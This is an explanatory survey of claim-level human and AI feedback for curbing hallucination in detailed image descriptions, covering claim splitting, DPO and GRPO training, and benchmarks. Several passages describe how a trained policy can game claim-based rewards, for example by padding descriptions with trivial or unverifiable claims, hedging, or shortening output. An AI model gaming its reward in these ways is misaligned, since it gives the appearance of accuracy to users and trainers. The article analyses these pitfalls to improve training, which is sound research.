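# Claim-level feedback from humans and AI against hallucination in detailed image descriptions

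## False claims in detailed image descriptions and the idea of checking them one by one

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. When asked to describe a photograph in detail, it writes a paragraph or more about the people, objects, colours, positions and lettering in the photograph. These descriptions help blind users and make image collections searchable, and developers use them in large numbers to train other models. But the descriptions mix true statements with hallucinations, which here means any statements that the image does not support.

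Guo, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models*, trace false claims to the way these models work. An encoder turns the image into vectors, a connecting module maps them into the space that a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. Visual detail can be lost in the connecting module. The training text is another source of error, because some of it comes from other models and contains their mistakes. The language model also has a language prior, which is its estimate of what is likely based on text alone. For example, many kitchens in books and on websites have a cat in them, so a sentence about a cat can be a likely continuation of a kitchen description whatever the picture shows.

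A model might describe a photograph of a kitchen like this: "A woman in a red apron stands at a stove. Two pans are on it, and a clock on the wall reads 11:20. A cat sleeps under the table." The photograph actually shows one pan, a clock that reads 10:10, and no cat. The rest of the description is correct.

The cat is an object error, and the second pan is a number error. Calling the apron blue would have been an attribute error, and placing the clock on the table instead of the wall would have been a position error. Saying that the woman was holding the pan when it was on the stove would have been a relation error, and misreading a label on a jar would have been an error about text in the image. The wrong time could count as an attribute error or a text error, and annotation schemes differ on such cases.

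In *RLHF-V* (2023), Yu, Yao and colleagues had people correct the wrong passages in about 1,400 model answers. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes. The mix of errors has probably changed since then. In *HalDec-Bench* (2026), Saito, Shinoda and colleagues found that attribute errors, such as wrong colours and textures, were the most common type for many of the newer models they tested. The mix also depends on the kind of picture. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the most common errors are wrong spatial relations in descriptions of film frames and posters, and misread text in descriptions of charts and screenshots.

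Long descriptions are the most prone to false claims, partly because they contain more claims. A claim here is a statement of one fact about the image that a reader can judge true or false on its own. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a description with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of being free of error. The risk for each claim also seems to grow as the text goes on. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) recorded where false objects appear in descriptions by three older models and found them concentrated towards the end. They then cropped the images to about a third of their area and, in a separate test, put two sentences about the image into the prompt and asked for other details. In both cases the false objects appeared earlier, which length alone would not predict. Their explanation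 is that a model has to continue a coherent text without repeating itself, so when it runs out of objects it has recognized, it adds likely ones. False objects also recurred across answers. With five different prompts for the same image, only about 30% of them appeared in just one answer.

The study used models such as LLaVA 1.5, so its exact curves may not hold for current ones. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) offers some newer support from conversations about images. It found a nearly flat error rate of 21–25% per turn when models received no conversation history, and concluded that long contexts make hallucination more likely.

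The best counts for recent models come from human annotators. Wang and colleagues had annotators correct descriptions by Google's Gemini-3-Pro, which averaged over 200 words. The annotators found at least one error in 26% of the descriptions of nature photographs, 41% for charts, 68% for screenshots, 88% for film frames and 90% for posters. The team had picked images likely to provoke errors, so the rates would be lower for ordinary photos. Saito and colleagues counted errors by sentence on a more varied set of images. They report that 6.5% of sentences were wrong for the strongest models, but attribute this figure to GPT-5 in one passage and to Gemini-3 in another. At that rate, again assuming independence, a description of eight sentences has about a 42% chance of containing a false one. Both studies tested models from the second half of 2025, and stronger ones have been released since.

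### Why one grade is not enough

Models are usually trained on human preferences by having people compare whole answers, or by having a judge (a person or model that checks claims or scores descriptions) grade each answer. This works badly for long descriptions. Suppose a second description of the kitchen has one pan and the right time, but calls the apron blue and puts a dog by the door. It is hard to say which description is better. Yu and colleagues report that annotators often cannot agree on such rankings, and that even a clear ranking does not give the correct answer. In this example, the ranking would not include the time on the clock.

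A score for the whole description has the same defect. A score of four out of ten for the kitchen description gives no information about the cat. The score can also improve because the model makes fewer claims, and therefore fewer false ones. In the *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) experiments, training on a judge's overall grade from 0 to 10 reduced hallucination, but the descriptions became shorter and left out more of what was in the picture.

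### Split, check, combine, train

Claim-level feedback judges each claim in a description separately instead of giving the whole description one grade. The methods differ a good deal in detail, but most follow the same four steps.

A language model, or sometimes a person, first splits the description into claims. The kitchen text might yield seven: there is a woman; she wears a red apron; she stands at a stove; two pans are on the stove; there is a clock on the wall; the clock reads 11:20; a cat sleeps under the table. A finer split would give more. Some methods work directly on segments of the original text, from a few words to a sentence long, instead of rewriting it as claims.

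The judge then checks each piece of the description against the image. In RLHF-V, people do this and rewrite the wrong segments. In *RLAIF-V* (2024), by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, a second vision-language model does the checking. The method turns each claim into a question, such as "Does the clock read 11:20?", and compares the second model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". Every later step depends on this check, and a judge that misreads the clock in the same way as the describing model will accept the wrong time.

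The third step combines the verdicts into a score. A perfect judge would reject three of the seven kitchen claims. RLAIF-V scores a description as minus the number of rejected claims, here −3. Other methods use precision, the share of a description's claims that the judge accepts, here 4/7. Counting rejected claims puts long descriptions at a disadvantage, while a model can raise its precision by adding safe, trivial claims. Adding "there is a floor" and "there is a wall" raises 4/7 to 6/9. Neither score accounts for omissions. Measuring them requires coverage, the share of what the description should mention that it does mention. Coverage requires something to compare the description with, usually a reference caption (a second description of the same image, by a human or a strong model).

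Finally, the combined scores or the corrections themselves are used to train the model, which is called the policy in this role. Splitting answers into claims takes extra work, but it is justified partly by more accurate preferences. Yu and colleagues found that humans agreed with 96.7% of the preferences built from separate claims, compared with 66.7% when the same kind of judge assessed whole answers.

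### How the verdicts train the model

Many of the methods turn their verdicts into preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, for instance a kitchen description with one false claim and another with three. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

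$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Here x is the image with its prompt, y_w the better answer and y_l the worse one. The policy gives an answer the probability π, and a frozen copy of the starting model gives it π_ref. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly departures from the frozen copy count. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the policy makes the better answer more likely, relative to the worse one, than the frozen copy does.

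The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, the words or word pieces the model writes one at a time. DPO weights all tokens equally, so how the two descriptions in a pair differ affects what the model learns. If they differ only in "10:10" and "11:20", most of the training signal comes from the time, but if they differ in wording throughout, the signal is spread over hundreds of tokens unrelated to the error.

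PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are reinforcement learning algorithms. The policy writes new descriptions during training, each receives a reward, and the algorithm raises the probability of outputs with above-average reward and lowers that of the others. The two differ mainly in how they get the average. PPO trains an additional model to predict the reward to expect. GRPO needs no such model, because it samples a group of outputs for one prompt and compares them with each other. For output j with reward R_j, the advantage is

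$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. If four descriptions of the kitchen contain three, two, two and one false claims, their rewards under RLAIF-V's count are −3, −2, −2 and −1, and their advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. *ClaimDiff-RL* uses groups of eight. The policy then maximizes, summed over tokens and averaged over the group,

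$$\min\left(\rho_t A_j,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_j\right),$$

where ρ_t is the probability of token t under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that wrote the sample. The clipping limits how far one round of updates can push a token's probability. PPO uses the same clipped form. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, keep it too, but normalize several rewards separately before adding them up.

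In this basic version, every token of a description receives the same advantage. If a description is penalized for a false claim about a cat, the whole description therefore becomes less likely, including the correct words about the red apron. Checking each claim separately does not fix this if the method then adds the verdicts up into one reward.

### What the benchmarks count

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR. It compares the object words in a description with the objects that annotators have marked in the image, usually a photograph from the COCO collection, whose labels cover 80 everyday categories. One version gives the share of object mentions that are false, and the other gives the share of descriptions with at least one false object. Object HalBench applies the same idea to detailed descriptions, using eight different prompts, and calls the two numbers the mention-level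 rate and the response-level rate. COCO labels cats but not pans or the time on a clock, so these measures would count one false mention in the kitchen description, the cat, and miss the second pan and the wrong time. Both rates also favor short descriptions, since one that mentions only the woman would avoid the error about the cat.

AMBER addresses the brevity problem with a coverage score, which is the share of the objects annotators listed for an image that the description mentions. The score covers only objects, so a bare list reading "woman, stove, pan, clock, table" could score very well. AMBER also has a second part, made of yes/no questions, that extends to attributes and relations, and some papers, including RLAIF-V, report only that part. POPE consists entirely of yes/no questions about whether an object is present ("Is there a cat in the image?"). Such questions are easy to grade,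 but the model never writes a description, and Yu and colleagues found that yes/no tests poorly reflect how models behave in long answers.

MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, most of which can be answered in a few words. GPT-4 grades the replies by comparing them with a human answer and a list of objects, without the image. Yu and colleagues found the lists too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, so they kept its grades for informativeness and had people count the false answers. They also built MHumanEval, which combines those 96 questions with 50 description tasks from Object HalBench. People read each answer and mark false statements of any type, which makes it the most trustworthy of these measures and the most expensive. With only 146 answers, a single one changes the result by 0.7 percentage points. The response-level rate also counts an answer with one false statement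 the same as an answer with ten.

The restriction to common objects is the most serious of these gaps. RLAIF-V's larger, 12-billion-parameter model had a false object in only 4.5% of its answers on Object HalBench, while human readers found a false statement in 35.6% of its answers on MHumanEval. The type of error doesn't explain the whole difference, because the tasks also differ, but reporting only the object rate would make the problem look nearly solved. Newer models also make fewer errors about whether objects exist than about other details. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 14.5% on whether objects exist, 23.3% on their attributes and 28.5% on the relations between them.

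## Splitting a description into claims

Methods that check a long answer claim by claim usually follow FActScore, a method for text that Min and colleagues published in 2023, although the idea of splitting texts into claims is decades older. FActScore measures the percentage of facts in a model-written biography that passages from Wikipedia support. A program cuts the biography into sentences, and a language model breaks each sentence into independent facts. The prompt includes eight worked examples, one of them picked for its similarity to the sentence. Another model then checks each fact against the Wikipedia passages.

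*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) studied the splitting step on its own. One example is "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A good split yields four claims: he was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic. A checker can then accept two and reject the other two, instead of having to mark the whole sentence wrong. Together, the claims should contain everything the sentence asserts and nothing more, and each should be as small as possible.

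Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FAITHSCORE*, adapted the procedure to answers about images. The image takes the place of Wikipedia, and there is an extra step at the start, because such answers mix description with commentary. ChatGPT cuts the answer at punctuation marks and labels each sub-sentence as descriptive or analytical. "The wooden ramp is placed on a sidewalk" is descriptive, while "which is a common location for skateboarding" is analytical and drops out. From the descriptive parts ChatGPT extracts facts of five types: entities, relations, colours, counts and other attributes. A vision-language model then checks each fact, and the score is

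$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} w_i^j\, s(e_i^j, I)}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} n_i},$$

where e_i^j is the j-th fact of type i, n_i is the number of facts of that type, and s is 1 if the image I supports the fact and 0 if not. Jing and colleagues set all the weights w to 1, which makes the score the same as precision.

To test the first step, three annotators labelled the 1,382 sub-sentences in 180 answers. ChatGPT matched their majority label in 90.7% of cases, and LLaMA-7B, a small open model, matched it in about 70%. Commentary made up nearly half of the sub-sentences overall but only a small part of the detailed descriptions. Mistakes at this step therefore probably matter less for descriptions than for other answers.

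### The kitchen description, step by step

In the kitchen description, the splitting model should replace "it" with "the stove", because a judge that receives only "Two pans are on it" has to guess what "it" is. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), which deals with text, uses a longer procedure. After splitting the sentences and resolving the pronouns, the model spells out implicit comparisons and links in time or cause, adds presuppositions, and revises each claim until it is concrete enough to check.

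A split of the kitchen description by hand could look like this:

1. There is a woman.
2. The woman is wearing a red apron.
3. The woman is standing at a stove.
4. There are two pans on the stove.
5. There is a clock on the wall.
6. The clock reads 11:20.
7. There is a cat.
8. The cat is sleeping under the table.

The photograph shows one pan, a clock at 10:10 and no cat, so claims 4, 6, 7 and 8 are false.

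Papers differ in how they present claims to the judge. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) gives the judge one claim at a time with the question "True or False?" and bases the verdict on the judge's answer probabilities, as in RLAIF-V. *Painting with Words* (2025) gives the judge the whole numbered list with the image and a reference caption, which provides some context for each claim. For *CAPEval* (2026), human annotators wrote yes/no questions from reference captions, about 50 per image. The wording of a question matters because "Is the cat asleep?" presupposes that there is a cat, while "Is there a cat asleep under the table?" does not.

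### Claims that do not split cleanly

The one invented cat makes two of the eight claims false. FaithScore's prompt produces such pairs by design. One of its worked examples, a couch with a cat lying on it, gives both "There is a cat" and "A cat is lying on a couch". If the model had written "a black cat", the same invention would have made three claims false. An invented object may deserve a larger penalty than a wrong colour, but here the size of the penalty depends on how many details the model happened to attach to the object.

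*Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) has the opposite rule. Its prompt requires as few claims as possible and forbids a general claim that a more specific one already covers, so the cat would produce only one claim. This loses some information, because a judge's rejection of "A cat is sleeping under the table" may mean that there is no cat or that the cat is awake.

"There are two pans on the stove" is partly right when the image shows only one pan on the stove. *VisExMEM* (2026) separates objects, attributes and counts, and replaces the yes/no verdict with a support score between 0 and 1. Judging the claim as a whole can be too harsh or too lenient. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), again on text, found that the checking model tended to accept compound claims when the evidence supported only part of them. A judge could likewise see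 one pan on the stove and accept "two pans".

A sensible rule from *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) is to split a conjunction whenever its parts could get different verdicts. But splitting mechanically can create errors. The prompt in *A Glance Is All You Need* splits "tall, thin, and pale" into three claims, which works, but splitting "a black and white dog" the same way gives "The dog is black" and "The dog is white", and a strict judge could reject both. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps several values of the same property in one claim and splits only different properties, actions or objects.

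Hedges are harder to handle. Suppose the model had written "A cat is possibly sleeping under the table." *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) instructs the splitting model to restate hedged claims as direct assertions, so the judge would check "A cat is sleeping under the table" and reject it. FaithScore, by contrast, treats "which is likely a swan" as analytical and does not check it. The same guess therefore receives either the full penalty or none, depending on the method. Leaving hedged claims unchecked lets a policy learn to add "possibly" to whatever it is unsure about, while removing the hedge means the policy gains nothing by expressing uncertainty. Keeping the hedge in the claim does not help much either, since it is almost always true that a cat is possibly under a table.

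### Mood, interpretation and the pointability rule

Many models often end a description with a sentence such as "The room feels warm and inviting," which a photograph can't confirm or refute. FaithScore removes such sentences before extracting facts, and Atabuzzaman and colleagues tell the splitting model to omit them. Under both approaches, the policy receives no penalty for writing them.

In BalCapRL, Ye and colleagues use a stricter rule they call pointability. The splitting model extracts every assertion, including commentary, but an assertion counts as correct only if it is true and a person could point to the thing in the image. "A red door", "on the left" and "sign reads STOP" pass, while "adds depth", "contrasting nicely", "happy" and "family" fail. Failed assertions stay in the denominator, so commentary lowers precision just as a false claim does.

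With the eight claims above, the kitchen description has a precision of 4/8, or 50%. If the model adds the sentence about the warm room, precision stays at 50% under FaithScore's approach. A lenient judge that accepts the sentence as true raises precision to 5/9, or 56%, so a policy could increase its score by adding more sentences like it. Under the pointability rule, the added sentence lowers precision to 4/9, or 44%.

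The rule also penalizes reasonable inferences, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. A judge can point to a man's hat, his apron and the kitchen, but not to the fact that he is a chef. For evaluation, as opposed to training, they use a looser version in which a claim passes if the judge can point to visible evidence that justifies it. "The road is wet" then passes if there are puddles, while "the person feels proud" still fails. This is closer to how people read pictures, but it leaves more to the judge's discretion.

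### How the split changes the score

The same description can get very different scores under different splitting rules, even from a judge that makes no mistakes. The finest split in the table below has one existence claim each for the woman, apron, stove, pan, clock, table and cat. Nine more claims cover the colour of the apron, who wears it, where the woman stands, the number and place of the pans, the place and time of the clock, whether the cat is asleep, and the cat's position.

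| Way of splitting the kitchen description | Units | False units | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| Claims, with the cat in a single claim | 7 | 3 | 57% |
| Claims, with the cat's existence separate | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Every object, attribute, count and relation separate | 16 | 5 | 69% |

Precision doubles from the coarsest split to the finest, but the number of false units also rises, so whether a finer split makes a description look more or less accurate depends on how a method combines its verdicts.

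Even when one splitting rule is used throughout, the choice of rule can change which description ranks higher. Suppose one new version of the description leaves out the cat but keeps the two pans and the wrong time, while another corrects the pans and the time but keeps the cat. With the seven-claim split, the first has two false claims and the second has one, so the second ranks higher. With eight claims, they tie at two each. With sixteen, the first has two and the second has three, so the first ranks higher. A method that builds preference pairs from these counts would train the policy in opposite directions under the seven-claim and sixteen-claim splits.

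Wanner and colleagues compared splitting methods on 6,000 biographies written by twelve language models. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44 depending on the method, and the FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of that range in scores is due to one method based on a grammatical parser, which produced claims like "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. When a prompted language model did the splitting, the scores stayed between 33.0% and 35.3%, and the coarsest and finest splits both scored 33.0%.

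When scores are averaged over thousands of texts, then, how finely a competent method splits them seems to matter little. A poor split can still change a ranking. GPT-4's biographies scored 55.9% and ChatGPT's 52.2% with FActScore's own splitting prompt, but 35.6% and 36.8% with the parser. Training is also more sensitive to the split than evaluation, because each preference pair or GRPO group compares only a few descriptions of one image. The worked examples in the prompt affected the number of claims more than the instruction did. Two prompts with the same examples and different instructions gave about 33 claims each, while new examples split by hand into the smallest possible facts gave 44.

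### How often the split goes wrong

Recent checks suggest that language models rarely invent claims when splitting text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 (3.2%) made no sense without their context, and three claims from the answers were left out. *VetScore* (2026), on veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 text segments (9%). The most common was a slight shift in meaning, followed by incomplete splits and unresolved references. Correcting these problems changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, but the average change across the whole sample was only 0.006.

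Both checks concern text, and the figures for images are older. Jing and colleagues found in 2023 that 2% of the facts ChatGPT extracted from a sample of 100 answers were invented. That figure leaves out missing and duplicated facts. For example, ChatGPT extracted "There are two suitcases" twice from a sentence about two black suitcases, so a wrong number would count as two errors. Extraction errors as a whole seem to have mattered more than the 2% suggests, because FaithScore's correlation with human ratings of faithfulness rose from 0.48 to 0.58 when annotators corrected the extracted facts and the judge stayed the same. A low rate of invented claims therefore does not show that a split is good, though current models very likely split better than the ChatGPT of 2023.

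Missing claims are the most awkward error for training, because the policy is not penalized for a false statement that never becomes a claim. Atabuzzaman and colleagues give an example in which a description of a pizza dinner is split into six claims. The claims include the "cozy and inviting atmosphere" but omit the fork, the knife, the two bowls and the bottle. This split probably comes from an older dataset, not from their own prompt.

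Invented claims are easier to handle. Wanner and colleagues recommend comparing each claim with its original sentence, which requires no image, and discarding any the sentence does not support. With their finest split, this removed 1.2 of 43.5 claims per biography. Asking the model to repair a split is riskier. In *CREDENCE* (2026), repairs meant to restore missing names sometimes added a relative clause, which turned a single claim back into a compound one.

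### Which unit to train on

Free-standing claims like the eight above are the easiest unit to check and count, and they can be compared with claims from a reference caption. Their weakness is that their wording may not appear in the description. "There is a cat" appears nowhere in the kitchen text, for example, so a training method must either find the words the claim came from or add up the verdicts on all the claims to give the whole description one score.

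Hu and colleagues use quotations to keep claims connected to the description. They split a human reference caption into claims, and for each claim that the new description supports or contradicts, the judge quotes the relevant passage. Each sentence then receives a label, but the labels can be misleading. A sentence counts as supported if it supports at least one reference claim, so the sentence about the pans and the clock would count as supported because there is a clock on the wall. The contradictions still lower the score of the whole description. Sentences that match no reference claim are labeled "generic". These include vague filler and, most likely, the sentence about the cat, because a reference caption seldom mentions that there is no cat.

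*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) splits a description into sub-sentences. ChatGPT extracts object, attribute and relation facts from each sub-sentence, a vision-language model checks them, and the sub-sentence gets one label for each type of fact. A single false fact marks the sub-sentence as wrong for that type, and a separate value marks types with no facts. In the kitchen text, "Two pans are on it" and "and a clock on the wall reads 11:20" would get separate labels. The labels therefore show which few words contain an error and what type of error it is, but correct words in the same sub-sentence, such as "a clock on the wall", are penalized too.

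Whole sentences are simpler still, because a program can find them without a language model and they don't need rewriting, which could lose information. People can also label them reliably. Saito and colleagues re-examined 539 of their sentence labels and found 97% correct. However, a false statement makes the whole sentence count as false, and the longer the sentence, the more true statements are mislabeled with it.

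Corrected text spans are the most precise unit because the training signal falls mostly on the words that changed. RLHF-V uses them. In the annotation template of *Beyond Seeing* (2026), a model tags the false claims inside the description, gives reasons and severity scores, and writes a corrected version. But correcting a claim requires more knowledge than rejecting it. To correct the time in the kitchen description, a person or model has to read the clock correctly, while rejecting the claim only requires seeing that the clock does not read 11:20.

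## Human corrections of single segments

In RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues gave human annotators an image, a prompt and a model's answer, and asked them to correct only the wrong segments. For example, an annotator would change "Two pans are" to "One pan is" and "11:20" to "10:10", and delete a sentence about a cat. The original and corrected answers then form a preference pair, with the corrected one marked as better.

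The argument for this format starts from a decomposition of the difference Y between the two answers in any preference pair:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.$$

Y_p is the true preference, for example that one answer contains fewer false statements. Y_s is a shallow bias, a feature such as frequent use of a certain word that happens to be more common in the better answers but is not why people prefer them. Y_n is noise from the many ways of wording the same content. Noise means the policy needs more data, but it does not skew what the policy learns. Bias is more harmful because the policy can learn the incidental feature instead of accuracy.

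If people rank two descriptions that a model wrote separately, the pair contains a lot of bias and noise. A corrected pair contains little of either, because both answers have the same style and order and nearly the same words. Some bias can still remain. If annotators fix many errors by deleting text, the corrected answers will be shorter on average, and the policy may learn to write less.

Yu and colleagues compared corrections with rankings by training the same model on 2,200 human rankings from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. About 200 corrections reduced hallucination as much as all 2,200 rankings. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the format may not be the only reason fewer corrections were needed.

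### Dense DPO

Plain DPO scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Yu and colleagues replace this sum with a weighted average, in a variant they call dense direct preference optimization:

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i|x,y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i|x,y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|.$$

Here y_u are the unchanged tokens and y_c the corrected ones. The weight γ is greater than 1, so corrected tokens count for more, and dividing by N keeps longer answers from scoring higher. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same. Yu and colleagues set γ to 5 and β to 0.5.

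If the annotator corrects only the time on the clock, and each of the 29 words in the kitchen description counts as one token, there are 28 unchanged tokens and one corrected token, so N is 28 + 5 = 33. The time has 5/33 of the weight, about 15%, and each other word has about 3%.

Most of the other words drop out when the loss compares the two answers. The 22 words before the time are identical and follow the same text, so their log-probabilities cancel. Only the time and the six words about the cat remain, and the probabilities of those six words may depend slightly on which time comes before them. If training has raised the probability of "10:10" from 10% to 20% and lowered that of "11:20" from 60% to 50%, without affecting the cat sentence, the term inside σ is

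$$0.5 \times \frac{5}{33} \times \left(\ln\frac{0.20}{0.10} - \ln\frac{0.50}{0.60}\right) \approx 0.066,$$

and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.661. With γ = 1, the term would be only 0.015.

If the annotator only deletes the cat sentence, the better answer has 23 words and the worse one has 29, six of which count as corrected. N is then 23 for the better answer and 53 for the worse one, so the shared words no longer cancel, and training also makes those words somewhat more likely.

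### What the corrections achieved

The roughly 1,400 corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Most corrections concerned objects, positions, numbers and attributes, while 5.3% concerned actions and 6.8% fell into other categories. Yu and colleagues used these pairs to train Muffin, a 2023 model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model.

On Object HalBench, the share of answers with a false object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. On MHumanEval, where people look for false statements of any type, the share of answers with at least one fell from 74.7% to 55.5% (from 109 to 81 of 146 answers). The paper's abstract reports a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate, which matches the drop in object errors on MHumanEval from 33.6% to 21.9%. For all error types together, the relative reduction is 25.7%.

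Some of this came from two changes besides the corrections. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions about photographs, with answers written by people. They also stopped cropping images at random during training, because a crop can remove an object that the text mentions and teach the model to describe things that aren't in the image. The table gives the percentage of MHumanEval answers with each type of error.

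| Model | Objects | Positions | Numbers | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Muffin with VQAv2 fine-tuning only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| RLHF-V with plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| RLHF-V with image cropping | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 59.6 |
| RLHF-V | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

Fine-tuning on VQAv2 alone produced half of the overall improvement and most of the improvement on numbers. It did not improve results on objects and positions, so those gains probably came from the corrections. Dense and plain DPO differ by three answers out of 146, too few to show that the weighting helps. This is not very surprising, since most of the shared words cancel in plain DPO too. Cropping made a difference of six answers, which is also weak evidence, but VQAv2 accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.1% with cropping.

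Yu and colleagues examined whether RLHF-V still mentions absent objects because they are typical of a scene. Across four kinds of scene, its rate of false mentions of common objects was on average 1.7 percentage points higher than across all images, compared with 9.2 points for LLaVA 1.5 and 5.0 for GPT-4V. But RLHF-V's rates were low to begin with. In kitchens, its rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, a relative increase of 55%, while LLaVA 1.5's rose from 18.9% to 23.9%, a relative increase of 26%. The corrections made false objects much rarer, but it is less clear that they weakened the language prior in particular.

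### Labels without corrections

Earlier in 2023, Gunjal, Yin and Bas had people label segments without correcting them (*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*). Their dataset, M-HalDetect, contains 16,000 descriptions by the model InstructBLIP, four for each of 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators, who first had to reach 85% accuracy on example tasks, marked segments as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, with "unsure" as a last resort. Analysis means interpretation that goes beyond what is directly visible, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life. Implausible interpretations count as inaccurate, and unmarked words count as accurate.

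These labels do not produce pairs of answers, so Gunjal and colleagues changed the DPO loss to work on single segments. They call the result fine-grained DPO, or FDPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)}\left[\log \sigma(\beta k)\right], \qquad k = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } c = 1 \\ -r & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}, \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Here y is one segment and x is everything before it, including the image and the prompt. The label c is 1 for accurate segments and 0 for inaccurate ones. Training makes accurate segments more likely and inaccurate ones less likely, and ignores segments with a neutral label.

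If an annotator marks "11:20" as inaccurate, FDPO lowers its probability, but the loss contains no information about the right time. The probability could shift to 11:25 as easily as to 10:10. Yu and colleagues criticize the method for this reason, but labelling a segment is less work for the annotator than correcting it.

Gunjal and colleagues had people rate descriptions of 50 new images, and found that FDPO raised the share of descriptive text that was accurate from 71% to 83%. They also trained a reward model on the labels and used it to pick the best of 64 descriptions. This reached 87% without changing InstructBLIP, but it requires generating 64 descriptions for each one used. These figures are not comparable with RLHF-V's, because they measure the share of words instead of the share of answers and come from a different model.

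The 83% was for a version that ignored analysis. When Gunjal and colleagues treated analysis as undesirable, accuracy was only 70%, slightly below the untrained model. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of such commentary, and they suspect that discouraging this sentence made the model keep describing after it had already covered what it could see. A penalty for commentary, such as the one in BalCapRL's pointability rule, could therefore have side effects. They also noticed that some descriptions from the better version had become slightly more generic, which their accuracy measure does not penalize.

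### Cost, disagreement and missed errors

Training RLHF-V took less than an hour on eight GPUs, so human labour was probably the main expense. Recent prices suggest a dataset of this size is affordable. For DetailVerifyBench, Wang and colleagues paid an annotation company 17 yuan for each long description with errors and 12 yuan for each one without. The 1,000 descriptions would have cost about 15,000 yuan, or roughly $2,000. The annotators cross-checked the work, and the team sent back any batch below a 97% acceptance threshold.

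The larger problem is having to repeat the work for every new model. In the supplement to RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues found that the published RLHF-V dataset contains no answers by LLaVA 1.5 7B, the model they wanted to improve. Muffin wrote 38.7% of the answers and the first LLaVA 28.8%. On MMHal-Bench, the distribution of LLaVA 1.5's hallucinations across categories correlated negatively with those of these two models. The benchmark is small, so the correlations are uncertain, but corrections of one model's mistakes may well be of limited use to another.

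People also disagree about where an error begins and ends. For *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), Mickus, Savelli and colleagues paid annotators about €15 an hour to mark false passages in 20,000 answers about images, with three people for each answer. In one answer, which claimed that a black sheep was grazing, one annotator marked four short passages, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked the entire answer. Agreement was highest on errors that people had written deliberately and lowest on randomly chosen model answers, which are closer to the data a training method has to use. *Enoki* (2026) describes a similar problem in text data, where annotators often mark a whole phrase around a small error. FDPO would penalize correct words if it used labels like these.

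Annotators may agree more when they rewrite a text than when they label its errors. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues had 40 people correct 150 Chinese text answers that others had already labelled. Agreement on which words were wrong was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for labelling. But the people who rewrote the answers could use Google or GPT-4o, while the earlier annotators had only Wikipedia, so the tools may explain part of the difference. The agreement score also covers only the deleted words, so two people who both delete "11:20" count as agreeing even if they replace it with different times.

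Rewriting took about four minutes per answer. At that speed, RLHF-V's 1,400 corrections would take about 93 hours, though checking an image is a different task from looking up facts.

Long descriptions make it harder for people to notice every error. For *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), annotators checked descriptions averaging 770 words and had trouble staying vigilant. Blurred edges, difficult lighting and partly hidden objects caused the most problems. The effect of a missed error on training depends on the method. If an annotator overlooks a hallucinated cat, it appears in both answers of an RLHF-V pair and has little effect, at least when the answers are equally long. In M-HalDetect, the unmarked cat counts as accurate, so FDPO makes the model more likely to mention it.

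### Human segment feedback since 2023

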